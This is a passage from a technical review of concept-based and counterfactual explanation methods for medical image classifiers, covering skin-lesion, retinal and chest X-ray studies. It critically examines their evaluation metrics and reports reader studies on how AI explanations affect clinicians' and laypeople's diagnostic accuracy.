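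With 10% of the concept labels, SSCBM and HyperCBM had almost the same diagnostic AUC, although SSCBM recognised the concepts much less well. HyperCBM also diagnosed better than it recognised concepts. Even with every label, its concept AUC was 0.715, while its diagnostic AUC was 0.925. Like a CEM, it represents each concept as a list of numbers, which can hold a lot of information that the concept's name doesn't cover.

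To test whether the diagnosis depends on the concepts, Yang and colleagues set every concept score above a threshold to zero. At the strictest threshold, 0.1, the diagnostic AUC fell from 0.867 to 0.702. This is evidence that the diagnosis depends on what the concept units contain, but it does not show that they contain the named findings.

Concept accuracy would have made the results look better than concept AUC does, especially on SkinCon, a set of 3,205 skin images with 22 concepts. With 10% of the labels, a standard CBM had a concept accuracy of 88% but a concept AUC of 0.505. This can happen when findings are rare. If a finding occurs in 12% of images, a model that always calls it absent has an accuracy of 88% and an AUC of 0.5.

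### Class frequencies as the only supervision

*Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Prior-guided Concept Predictor (PCP). PCP learns from images, diagnoses and a table of how often each finding occurs with each diagnosis, without concept labels for individual patients.

For every training image, the PCP draws a random list of findings from this table. If 97% of melanomas have an atypical pigment network, about 97% of the lists for melanomas will include one. The list influences which concepts the network emphasises for that image, and four losses then shape the result:

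- A triplet loss moves images with the same diagnosis closer together in the network's representation and pushes other images away.
- A matching loss rewards concept scores that resemble the frequencies for the correct diagnosis more than those for other diagnoses.
- A KL loss keeps each concept's average score within a diagnosis close to its frequency in the table.
- An entropy loss makes the network concentrate on a few concepts per image.

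After training, the PCP needs only an image. But nothing in its training indicates which melanomas have an atypical network, so testing whether it recognizes one requires real labels for individual images.

Nahiduzzaman and colleagues ran such a test on PH2, with eight concepts, and on WBCatt, which has 10,198 images of white blood cells. WBCatt covers five cell types and 29 concepts, such as the shape of the nucleus. All figures in the table are F1 scores in per cent:

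| Method | Concept labels used | Concepts, WBCatt | Concepts, PH2 | Diagnosis, WBCatt | Diagnosis, PH2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised models | Every training image | 88.8 | 75.4 | 96.1 | 77.1 |
| PCP with a CBM | Frequencies only | 79.0 | 69.0 | 95.2 | 45.2 |
| Best VLM | None | 41.4 | 43.8 | – | – |

The PCP predicted the concepts far more accurately than any of the four VLMs. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues report a gain in concept accuracy of more than 30%, but the gain over the best VLM was 32 percentage points on WBCatt and only 13 on PH2.

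The WBCatt result may be weak evidence of how well the PCP recognizes concepts within a cell type. The diagnosis is the cell type, which an ordinary network identifies almost perfectly, and many of the concepts largely depend on it. A program could identify the cell type and look up its usual nucleus and granules in the table. Comparing the PCP with such a program would show how much the PCP learned about individual cells.

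On PH2, the PCP still predicted concepts well, but its F1 score for diagnosis was only 45.2. If that score gives nevi and melanomas equal weight, always answering "nevus" would score about 44, so the diagnoses were close to useless. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues attribute the result to the small dataset and to noisy frequencies for important concepts such as the atypical network. The PCP did much better with variational information pursuit (V-IP), which queries one concept at a time and can skip unreliable ones. It reached 87.5, compared with 90.0 for V-IP trained on true concept labels.

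Two further datasets had no concept labels in these experiments: HAM10000 and CXR4, a collection of chest radiographs covering COVID-19, pneumonia, tuberculosis and normal lungs. A language model generated the frequencies for both. Checking the concept scores against those frequencies would not test them on individual images. Suppose 70 of 100 melanomas have an atypical network, and the table correctly lists 70%. An imaging model could mark the feature in all 30 lesions that lack it and in only 40 of the 70 that have it. Its total of 70 would match the table exactly, but it would be right about only 40 lesions. If the language model's frequency were wrong, close agreement would be even weaker evidence that the scores are right.

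On PH2, the average score for an atypical network in melanomas was 0.00 without the KL loss, although the frequency in the table was 0.97. Adding the loss made the average match the table, but the concept's F1 score was still only 61%.

On HAM10000 and CXR4, the PCP with a CBM had diagnostic F1 scores of 77.7 and 82.7, compared with 85.9 and 88.2 for an ordinary network. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues take this as a sign that the PCP learned meaningful concepts. This seems too optimistic, since Schrodi and colleagues found that a model can diagnose accurately even from random directions, given enough of them.

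### Labels borrowed from a vision-language model

For a label-free CBM, a language model proposes phrases that might describe each class, and CLIP scores how well each phrase fits an image. The CBM then trains on these scores instead of human labels. Every unit has a name from the start, but the accuracy of that name depends on how well CLIP can match the phrase to images.

Two specialist VLMs performed at about chance level on the findings that matter in cancer imaging. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, the hybrid CBM paper, tested Mammo-CLIP, which was trained on mammograms and their reports, and CT-CLIP, which was trained on chest CT scans and their reports. For every concept, each model received one phrase describing it as present and one describing it as absent. Concept AUCs were around 0.50, and diagnoses based on these scores were much worse than those of the trained CBMs. The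 paper notes that such models learn broad information, often about whole organs, while concepts such as margin and shape are details of a single lesion.

The VLMs that Nahiduzzaman and colleagues tested had similar trouble. On WBCatt, SigLIP was correct on 58% of the concepts but had an F1 score of 4.6%, which suggests that it rarely recognised a concept that was present. These tests used the VLM scores directly. A CBM trained on the scores might do somewhat better, because training on many images can average out random errors, but it could learn almost nothing from scores at chance level. In dermoscopy, Patrício and colleagues had more success with VLMs tuned on skin images.

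Label-free CBMs have also served as a baseline for models that discover their own concepts. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) compared their model, AnyBottle, with a label-free CBM and three other models on six image datasets. Five of the datasets show everyday objects, plants and animals, and one shows skin lesions. For each concept, they measured how well the images that activate it most belong together. AnyBottle's concepts were more consistent in 22 of the 24 comparisons. This measure doesn't test whether the label-free CBM's concept names were correct, since a unit called "irregular border" could respond consistently to hair.

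### No concept labels at all

A fully annotation-free model called G-CBM has some of the best diagnostic results. In *Beyond Heatmaps*, Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) cut training images into overlapping patches and use matrix factorisation to find 6 to 16 concepts in a frozen network's activations. For a new image, the model scores how strongly each patch expresses each concept and ignores scores below a threshold. If a patch scores 0.6 on one concept and 0.3 on another, a threshold of 0.5 keeps only the first.

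The model then collects the features of the matching patches for each concept. A graph attention network, which lets the concepts influence one another, computes the diagnosis from these collections. On PH2, G-CBM had a diagnostic AUC of 0.960 and used an average of two of its ten concepts per image. On HAM10000, it had an AUC of 0.923 and used an average of 3.8 of its nine concepts.

Even in an explanation with only two concepts, each concept passes much more than a score to the graph network. These results come from a standard ResNet-50, whose last convolutional layer produces 2,048 features, and every active concept carries a weighted average of them. The concepts therefore determine which parts of the lesion count, but the graph network can use almost any information from those parts. When Hossain and colleagues replaced the graph network with a linear classifier, the AUC fell to 0.887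 on PH2 and 0.850 on HAM10000, below that of the ordinary ResNet-50 on both datasets.

The results for the supervised comparators come from their original papers, so the models may not have been tested on the same images. On Derm7pt, G-CBM's AUC of 0.868 was higher than six of the seven supervised results (0.730 to 0.856) and lower than the seventh (0.886). On PH2, its AUC was higher than three supervised results (0.783 to 0.923) and lower than three others (0.976 to 0.982). HAM10000 had no supervised comparators.

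The PH2 test set is too small to interpret differences of 0.02 in AUC between models. Hossain and colleagues held back 15% of the images for testing, or about 30, of which perhaps six were melanomas. Six melanomas and 24 nevi form 144 pairs, so an AUC of 0.960 means the model ranked about six pairs in the wrong order.

The claim that discovered concepts improve the diagnosis holds for ResNet-50 but not for MobileNet-V2. G-CBM improved on an ordinary ResNet-50 on all three skin datasets. With MobileNet-V2, it did worse than the ordinary network on all three, and on Derm7pt the AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.830.

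None of these figures measures recognition. People added descriptions such as "pigment-pattern-like" to G-CBM's concepts after looking at the patches that best matched each one, and a concept with that description might respond to any dark, textured area. By contrast, *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) presents XpertXAI, a chest X-ray model built on concepts guided by experts. PH2 and Derm7pt have concept labels, so researchers could easily check how well each discovered concept separates held-out lesions with a finding from those without it, but Hossain and colleagues do not report such a check.

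They did test whether the model uses the concepts, by deleting them in order of estimated importance and recording how fast the model's confidence fell. On PH2, the average confidence was 0.742 when they deleted the most important concepts first and 0.899 when they deleted them in random order. Random order is a weak control when only two of ten concepts are active, because deleting an inactive concept changes nothing, so any ranking that put the active concepts first would beat a random one. Shuffling only the active concepts would be a harder test.

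AnyBottle shows how many concepts a skin classifier may need when each one contributes only a single number. It starts with the units of an SAE and an ordinary classifier, its "teacher". In each round, it adds the unit that best accounts for the remaining difference between its output and the teacher's. On three of the everyday datasets, it reached 90% of its final accuracy with 27 concepts or fewer. On ISIC-7, a set of skin lesions with seven diagnoses, it needed 135 concepts to reach 90% and more than twice as many to reach 98%. G-CBM used nine concepts on HAM10000, but it had an easier task, with only melanomas and nevi to tell apart, and each of its concepts carried far more information.

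AnyBottle came within two percentage points of its teacher's accuracy on ISIC-7. Stammer and colleagues point out that it selects concepts for agreement with the teacher, whether or not they are medically correct. If the teacher relies on a ruler, AnyBottle will probably include a unit that responds to rulers. That would be useful to someone looking for shortcuts, provided the unit is named correctly. Stammer and colleagues suggest that people check the names, which is much easier for a few dozen units than for thousands.

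### An early comparison in retinopathy

Explaining a finished classifier avoids any loss of diagnostic accuracy, because the classifier doesn't change. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (Storås and Sundgaard, 2024) compared this approach with CBMs on photographs of the retina. The models graded diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4, and the concepts were six findings that doctors use for grading, such as haemorrhages and abnormal new blood vessels.

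They trained an ordinary classifier on four collections and explained it with TCAV, using 45 images with each finding and 45 without. Only one of the four collections, FGADR, had the labels for all six findings that a CBM needs. By leaving out the two rarest findings, Storås and Sundgaard could train a second CBM on three further collections. The table gives accuracy, with balanced accuracy, which counts every grade equally, in brackets:

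| Method | Concept labels used | Concept accuracy on FGADR | Diagnosis, all four collections | Diagnosis, FGADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier explained with TCAV | 90 example images per test | Not reported | 81.2% (62.3%) | 66.7% (55.2%) |
| CBM with four concepts | Every training image | 82.5% | 71.9% (44.8%) | 52.9% (51.7%) |
| CBM with six concepts | Every training image | 86.2% | 24.8% (39.9%) | 55.0% (56.0%) |

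The six-concept CBM was right about most findings on FGADR, but its grading accuracy was only 24.8% on the combined test set, which came mostly from other collections. Always answering "grade 0" would have been far more accurate, because about 68% of the images in the four collections show healthy eyes. Only 5% of FGADR images are grade 0, which may have biased the final layer toward predicting disease.

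Storås and Sundgaard attribute the poor generalisation to limited training data. FGADR has 1,842 images, while the four collections have more than 42,000. The comparison therefore does not show that a bottleneck itself reduces accuracy this much. On FGADR's own test images, the six-concept CBM had about the same balanced accuracy as the ordinary classifier, though its plain accuracy was lower. In 2023, a hospital could not have avoided the problem just by collecting more images, because someone would have had to label the findings in them.

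The CBM's advantage was that users could correct it. When Storås and Sundgaard corrected wrong concept predictions only in images with a wrong diagnosis, balanced accuracy on FGADR rose from 56.0% to 69.4%. But to do the same, a doctor would have to know in advance which diagnoses were wrong. When they corrected the concepts in all test images, balanced accuracy rose only to 59.0%, and plain accuracy fell from 55.0% to 54.0%.

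## Clinicians' judgements of the two kinds of explanation

Clinicians can judge a concept explanation by comparing it with the image, even if nobody has labelled the concepts. They can also describe patterns that are not on any list of concepts. However, they cannot see the model's calculation, so they may find an explanation convincing even when it is wrong about the model.

### An expert's list against concepts learned from reports

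Rafferty and colleagues compared a supervised and an annotation-free bottleneck model on chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR. The supervised model, XpertXAI, has 17 concepts that a consultant radiologist chose, such as "mass", "irregular hilum" and "consolidation". The radiologist took about 20 minutes to list the concepts for five diseases and for healthy lungs. A program then searched the radiology reports for matching phrases, skipped negative mentions such as "no effusion", and turned the rest into concept labels. The annotation-free model, XCBs, extracts its concepts from the reports with an attention mechanism and doesn't need an expert's list.

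Both models therefore need radiologists' written reports for training. The comparison tests the value of the expert's list, not of having a person label every image.

Each model explains its diagnosis by listing its strongest concepts. Rafferty and colleagues checked these lists against the concepts in the reports of 3,590 test images. They also tested CXR-LLaVA, a VLM that writes a full report:

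| Model | Concepts counted | Precision | Recall | Reported F1 | F1 from precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XpertXAI | Top two | 0.772 | 0.882 | 0.842 | 0.823 |
| XCBs | Top five | 0.588 | 0.854 | 0.799 | 0.697 |
| CXR-LLaVA | All in its report | 0.713 | 0.418 | 0.658 | 0.527 |

The last column shows F1 calculated directly from precision P and recall R, as 2PR/(P + R). It is lower than the reported F1 in every row. Averaging over concepts can make the two values differ, but if precision, recall and F1 are all averaged with the same weights, the average F1 cannot be higher than the value in the last column. Rafferty and colleagues do not explain the difference. XpertXAI leads XCBs by 0.13 in the last column, about three times the reported lead of 0.04.

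But the test also favoured XpertXAI, because the models listed different numbers of concepts. If a report mentions only a mass and an irregular hilum (the root of the lung), a model that lists just those two concepts has a precision and recall of 1. A model that has to list five can also have a recall of 1, but its precision can't exceed 0.4, however well it ranks the concepts.

The published figures suggest that the counting differed in some further way. If Rafferty and colleagues pooled the counts over all images, XpertXAI's precision and recall at two concepts per image would imply 1.75 reference concepts per report. The precision and recall of XCBs at five concepts per image would imply 3.4. These numbers should be equal, because both models were compared with the same reports.

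The reference concepts also favoured XpertXAI because they came from the radiologist's phrase list that had supplied its training labels. XCBs did not use that list, so the comparison could count a finding as an error if their concepts worded it differently. Some of the gap may therefore reflect vocabulary rather than what each model recognises in the image. A fairer test would use the same number of concepts for both models and have radiologists mark the findings on the images.

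### One radiologist's ratings of 60 images

A radiologist with more than ten years of experience also rated the explanations of 60 images, 40 with cancer and 20 healthy, on a scale from 0 (fully irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). Heatmaps from three common methods mostly scored 0, and the radiologist noted that they often highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. XCBs often scored 2 or 3 on the cancers but did worse on healthy images, where they tended to list findings that were not there. XpertXAI scored 3 on every healthy image and on most of the cancers. The radiologist's only criticism of it was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules, which differ mainly in size.

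For one image with a mass at the hilum, XpertXAI listed "mass" and "irregular hilum". XCBs also found the mass but added a consolidation that was not there, and scored 2. CXR-LLaVA missed the mass and suggested a collapsed lung. The heatmaps scored 0 or 1.

The results on healthy images may depend more on the format of the explanations than on how well the models recognise such images. XpertXAI has a concept called "unremarkable", which is all the explanation a radiologist needs for a normal image. XCBs list five concepts for every image, ranked by the absolute value of their scores, so they have no obvious way to show that there is nothing to report.

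Rafferty and colleagues do not say whether the rater had also chosen the vocabulary. They use "our expert radiologist" for both the rater and the person who grouped the phrases into concepts, which suggests that one person did both. If so, the rater was judging explanations written in their own terms. Hiding the names of the methods would have helped little, because the rater could still have told a list of two concepts from a list of five, a heatmap or a paragraph of text.

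With one rater, we also can't tell how much another radiologist would agree. Dermatologists' agreement on the findings in skin lesions ranged from moderate to almost none, and "mostly relevant" is a vaguer judgement than whether a lesion has streaks. The number of images is also small, so a perfect result on 20 healthy images is compatible with a true success rate of about 86%.

High ratings would not establish that the listed concepts led to the diagnosis, even though XpertXAI is a strict CBM. Its final step is a decision tree that receives all 17 scores, but the explanation shows only the two highest. The tree might diagnose cancer because the score for "unremarkable" is low, without using the score for "irregular hilum". Showing the tree's path for each image would be easy and would explain the diagnosis better.

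The tree leaves little room for leakage, which is an advantage over the final layers of many CBMs. Rafferty and colleagues trained it on yes-or-no concepts from the reports, so it only checks whether each score is above or below a cut-off.

The diagnoses deserve some caution because MIMIC-CXR's labels come from the same reports as the concepts, and "lung cancer" here is the dataset's broader category "lung lesion". Some concepts also repeat the diagnosis. The only concept for cardiomegaly, for example, is "enlarged heart", which is what the term means. A radiologist would rightly rate that explanation as relevant, even though it adds very little to the diagnosis.

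### Altering an image until the prediction changes

Clinicians can also name what an annotation-free method finds, as the gastroenterologist did for the capsule endoscopy images. In that study, the patterns came from an image generator that had no connection to the classifier. In two other studies from 2023, the classifier guided the generator's training, so the generator learned to redraw an image in ways that change the prediction, producing what is called a counterfactual. For example, a dermatologist could compare an image of a mole classified as benign with a counterfactual classified as melanoma and see that the mole became darker.

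This is better evidence that the classifier uses a concept than naming an SAE unit from its top-scoring images, because each pair of images comes with a measured change in the output. It isn't conclusive, because a clinician can only name the changes they notice. For example, if the generator makes the skin pinker and also adds a faint texture that nobody notices, the dermatologist will write "pinker skin" even if the classifier responds only to the texture.

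### Five skin cancer classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), applied this approach to five classifiers that separate melanomas from similar-looking lesions. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, appeared in December 2023. Two of the classifiers were phone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeepDerm was a reproduction of a well-known academic model, and ModelDerm was an academic model whose later version has European approval. The fifth was a smaller version of a competition winner.

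For each classifier, the researchers trained one generator on dermoscopic images and another on ordinary photographs. They trained each generator to produce realistic images, to make the classifier give a chosen output, and to change the image in a way that the generator could undo. The last requirement discourages the generator from drawing a different lesion.

For each lesion, the generator produced one version that the classifier predicted was benign and one that it predicted was malignant. The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other rather than with the original. If the generator slightly blurs every image, both versions are blurred, so nobody will mistake the blur for something the classifier responds to.

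Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, then worked through the pairs independently:

1. They rejected images with visible artefacts. The 192 lesions that remained had passed for all five classifiers, which gave 960 pairs.
2. For each pair, they picked the image that looked more like a melanoma. They did not know which image the classifier had called malignant, or which classifier the pair came from.
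3. They described every difference they saw. For the first 100 pairs they wrote freely, and the researchers grouped their descriptions into a list. After that they could choose from the list or add new descriptions.

At about half an hour for 20 pairs, this comes to 24 hours of work for each dermatologist. It is a lot more than the 20 minutes for XpertXAI's list, but far less than labelling a large collection, and it can reveal attributes that no expert would have thought to list. The attributes included:

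| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Atypical pigment network | Towards melanoma for three classifiers on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Blue-white veil | Towards melanoma for some, most clearly the competition model | Yes |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Towards benign for DeepDerm, towards melanoma for Scanoma | No established use |
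| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards melanoma on photographs | No established use |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma on photographs | No established use |

DeGrave and colleagues checked one of these attributes, pinkness, without the generator. They used a standard formula to shift the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images. Pinker images looked more benign to DeepDerm and more malignant to Scanoma, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. The largest average change in output was 0.17. These results rule out a hidden texture as the whole explanation for pinkness and show that a camera's colour settings can change a prediction. Most of the other attributes have not been checked this way, because no formula can add a pigment network to a lesion without altering anything else.

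The darker surrounding skin is harder to interpret because it could represent skin tone, dim lighting or the camera's exposure. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish these in their images, but any of them would be a problem. The effect was strongest for the competition model, whose training images showed only light skin.

How often the dermatologists noted an attribute is only a rough guide to its importance. A change can be hard to see but have a large effect on the output, and an attribute that few lesions have cannot be noted often. The researchers also averaged over the two dermatologists, so an attribute that one noted in 40% of pairs and the other never noted would score 20%. They caution that people may miss patterns peculiar to neural networks, and that the method gives little information about features that are rare in the images. The method therefore provides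 evidence that a classifier uses certain attributes, but does not show that it has found all the attributes the classifier uses.

### Eight tasks and a mixed panel

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) covers eight tasks using retinal photographs, photographs of the front of the eye, and chest X-rays. Clinicians can do some of these tasks, such as detecting a cataract, but aren't trained to do others, such as telling from a retinal photograph whether a patient smokes.

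Lang and colleagues' generator, StylEx, has 5,952 internal numbers that control the image's appearance. They discarded 2,048 of these because they tended to cause crude, unrealistic changes. They raised and lowered each of the others by four standard deviations in 1,000 images, and kept those that often changed the classifier's output by more than 0.15 in a consistent direction. They set the exact threshold by hand so that about ten attributes per classifier remained. Changing one number at a time makes it easier to link an effect to a single attribute than in the dermatology study, where a pair of images could differ in several ways.

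One ophthalmologist reviewed the attributes for both kinds of eye photograph, and one radiologist those for the chest X-rays. Social scientists and engineers then read the clinicians' notes and added their own before the whole panel discussed each attribute. The panel saw how the prediction changed with the attribute, whereas the two dermatologists had not. Some of the attributes and the panel's interpretations were:

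| Prediction | Attribute that raised it | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Smoker | Wider retinal veins | Known association, hard to separate from heart disease |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Confounding, since women more often wear eyeliner and have low haemoglobin |
| High blood sugar | Paler eyelid margin | Possibly new, perhaps related to gland disease |
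| Abnormal chest X-ray | Darker image | Possibly bedside imaging of sicker patients |
| Male sex | More visible vessels behind the retina | Opposite of earlier findings, perhaps specific to the dataset |

Eyeliner is the kind of attribute that TCAV or a CBM with a list of clinical findings would miss.

The panel's first explanations were not always right. Corneal arcus, a pale ring at the edge of the cornea, becomes more common with age. Medical experts who did not yet know the direction of the effect expected it to go with higher blood sugar, but it lowered the predicted value. The eventual explanation was that the images came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain tend to be healthier. Plots of the data supported this, but someone who knew only the medicine would have had little reason to look for it.

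A classifier that predicted patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays posed a similar puzzle. It was less likely to predict "Black" when the collarbones appeared higher, as they tend to in bedside X-rays. The panel expected Black patients to have more of these X-rays because they are in hospital more often, which would have produced the opposite effect. In this dataset, however, 68.9% of Black patients' X-rays were of the bedside type, compared with 75.9% of white patients', which fits the classifier's behaviour. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a summary also titled *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, describe the attribute as a possible confounder and suggest that data collection or access to care may play a part.

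Even the description of an attribute can be wrong. In the results, Lang and colleagues describe the darker chest X-rays as overexposed, but in the abstract they attribute the effect to underexposure. To correct the problem, a hospital would need to know which is right.

The choice of attributes also affected how medically sensible the results look. There was no time to discuss all of them, so one expert in each field chose some in advance. The criteria included whether the change was clearly visible and whether it seemed physiologically plausible. These criteria are reasonable for finding new biological signals, but an auditor looking for shortcuts would want to see the implausible attributes first. The share of sensible attributes in the published selection therefore does not indicate how sensible the classifiers are.

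Lang and colleagues report that, for some attributes, the experts could see that the image changed but could not clearly describe or explain the change. These attributes may affect the prediction as much as the eyeliner does. Leaving them out would make an explanation easier to read but less complete.

Both the eyeliner and the eyelid results also depend on classifiers of limited accuracy. Lang and colleagues aimed for an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, but four of the eight tasks fell below that, and the classifiers for blood sugar and smoking reached only about 0.70. It is still useful to know that a weak classifier relies on eyeliner, but a new association found with a weak classifier is less likely to hold in other patients.

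Lang and colleagues stress that their method does not establish causes. When the generator changes the eyeliner, the classifier's output changes, which is fairly good evidence that eyeliner, or something that changes with it, affects the output, but no evidence that it affects a patient's blood. The researchers see the attributes as hypotheses for further study, and they warn that the method may not reliably explain the prediction for an individual patient.

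### More realistic images since then

A more recent study, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025), used a diffusion model, which builds images by gradually removing noise. The model turned healthy retinal photographs into diseased ones and the reverse. Ophthalmologists and AI researchers tried to pick out the generated image from among real ones. They could not do so for ordinary retinal photographs but did better than chance on cross-sectional scans of the retina.

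These experts judged whether the images looked real and contained signs of disease, but did not try to discover unknown attributes. The researchers propose using the images mainly to teach clinicians and patients. A realistic haemorrhage in the right place serves that purpose regardless of what the classifier responds to.

The method that makes these images realistic also makes them harder to interpret as explanations of the classifier. An ordinary classifier gives poor guidance to a diffusion model, so Ilanchezian and colleagues combined it with a second classifier, trained to resist small perturbations of the image. The combined guidance stays close to what the first classifier alone would give, but the details come partly from the second classifier and from the diffusion model, which was trained on many images of diseased eyes. A convincing haemorrhage in the result might therefore come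 from the diffusion model's training data, even if the first classifier responds mostly to something else nearby. Editing only the haemorrhage and running the first classifier again would test this.

### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a clinician, and faithful if it describes what the model responded to. In the earlier example of a melanoma classifier that relies on a ruler, "atypical pigment network" would be a plausible explanation of the diagnosis and "ruler" a faithful one. A dermatologist who rated both for clinical relevance would rate "atypical pigment network" higher, even though the model did not rely on it.

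The ratings of XpertXAI measure plausibility and, to some extent, recognition, because the radiologist could see whether the listed findings were in the image. The same is true of the MedCBR study, in which a radiologist gave nearly perfect scores to the explanations of a model that missed most of the cancers. Descriptions of counterfactual images provide evidence of faithfulness, because people describe these images only after the classifier's output has changed.

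A model's agreement with clinicians doesn't show it is accurate, either. DeGrave and colleagues found that the dermatologists agreed with Scanoma more than with any other classifier about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers were better at identifying melanomas.

Fluent text is especially easy to mistake for a faithful explanation. When Rafferty and colleagues asked CXR-LLaVA whether a healthy chest X-ray showed any features of lung cancer, it usually answered correctly that there were none. When they asked which features of the same image indicated lung cancer, it often confidently described disease. The difference came from the wording of the question.

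An implausible explanation can be the most useful result of an audit when it reveals a fault in the classifier, as with the eyeliner, but it can also mean that the explanation method has failed. Clinicians would give low ratings in both cases, so a team that selects explanation methods by ratings alone may discard the ones that reveal faults. Removing the suspicious feature from some images and checking whether the predictions change would show whether the classifier relies on it.

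### Do explanations help people decide?

A faithful explanation that clinicians find plausible may not improve their diagnoses. They might have reached the right answer without it, or it may lead them to accept a wrong prediction. Testing this requires a reader study, in which people diagnose the same kind of images with and without the explanation.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments with photographs of skin. The 623 participants in the first had no medical training and had to tell melanomas from ordinary moles. Each saw 12 images with the AI's prediction and confidence, and the AI was right about ten of them. Some also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a general-purpose VLM.

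None of these explanations used concepts from the classifier. The written one resembles a concept explanation, since it refers to findings such as asymmetry or an uneven border. But GPT-4V wrote it to support a prediction that another model had made, so nothing ensured that it was faithful. The experiment therefore gives some idea of how people react to explanations that are merely plausible. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the AI's advice:

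| Advice | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. We would expect this if explanations only made people follow the AI more often, without helping them recognise its mistakes. Written explanations came out ahead overall because the AI was right 83% of the time. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right half the time, written explanations would lower accuracy by 3.9 points, and the prediction alone would lower it by 3.0. Written explanations would be the better choice only if the AI were right more than about 58% of the time.

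GPT-4V rarely invented findings. More often it cited features that were only partly present or hard to judge. When the AI wrongly called one unusual mole a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match, which was a fair description but not a reason to trust the diagnosis. Concept explanations could mislead people in the same way, because many benign lesions have one or two of the findings on a melanoma checklist.

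The second experiment, with 153 primary care physicians, had a different result. They named up to three possible diagnoses for each image, and the images covered a wide range of skin diseases. Without the AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and advice raised this by 21.5 points. The AI's prediction helped them most when it came without an explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that experienced physicians resisted the AI's errors and benefited whether or not it was right.

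The physicians' low starting accuracy of 11.5% may account for some of that resistance, because wrong advice does no harm when the diagnosis would have been wrong anyway. Each physician also saw an average of only 2.5 images with a wrong prediction, or about 96 such decisions for each type of advice, which is too few to detect a difference of a few percentage points between explanations. Specialists reading images in their own field start from a much higher accuracy, so wrong advice could lower it more.

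In both experiments, when the AI misread an image, people did worse if they saw its advice before making their own diagnosis. This may be relevant to CBMs, where clinicians can correct the concept scores. A radiologist who has already read "spiculation: 0.9" may be more inclined to see spicules, so it would be safer for radiologists to record their findings before seeing the scores.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) study how different formats of explanations written by language models affect physicians' diagnostic accuracy. A trial would also have to vary where the explanation comes from to show whether faithful concepts are worth the effort of obtaining them. One group of clinicians could see only the prediction, a second the prediction and the concepts the model used, and a third the prediction and an equally fluent list of findings that fits the diagnosis but has no connection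 to the model. If the second group did no better than the third on images the model got wrong, faithfulness would still matter for auditing the model but would not be helping clinicians catch its errors.
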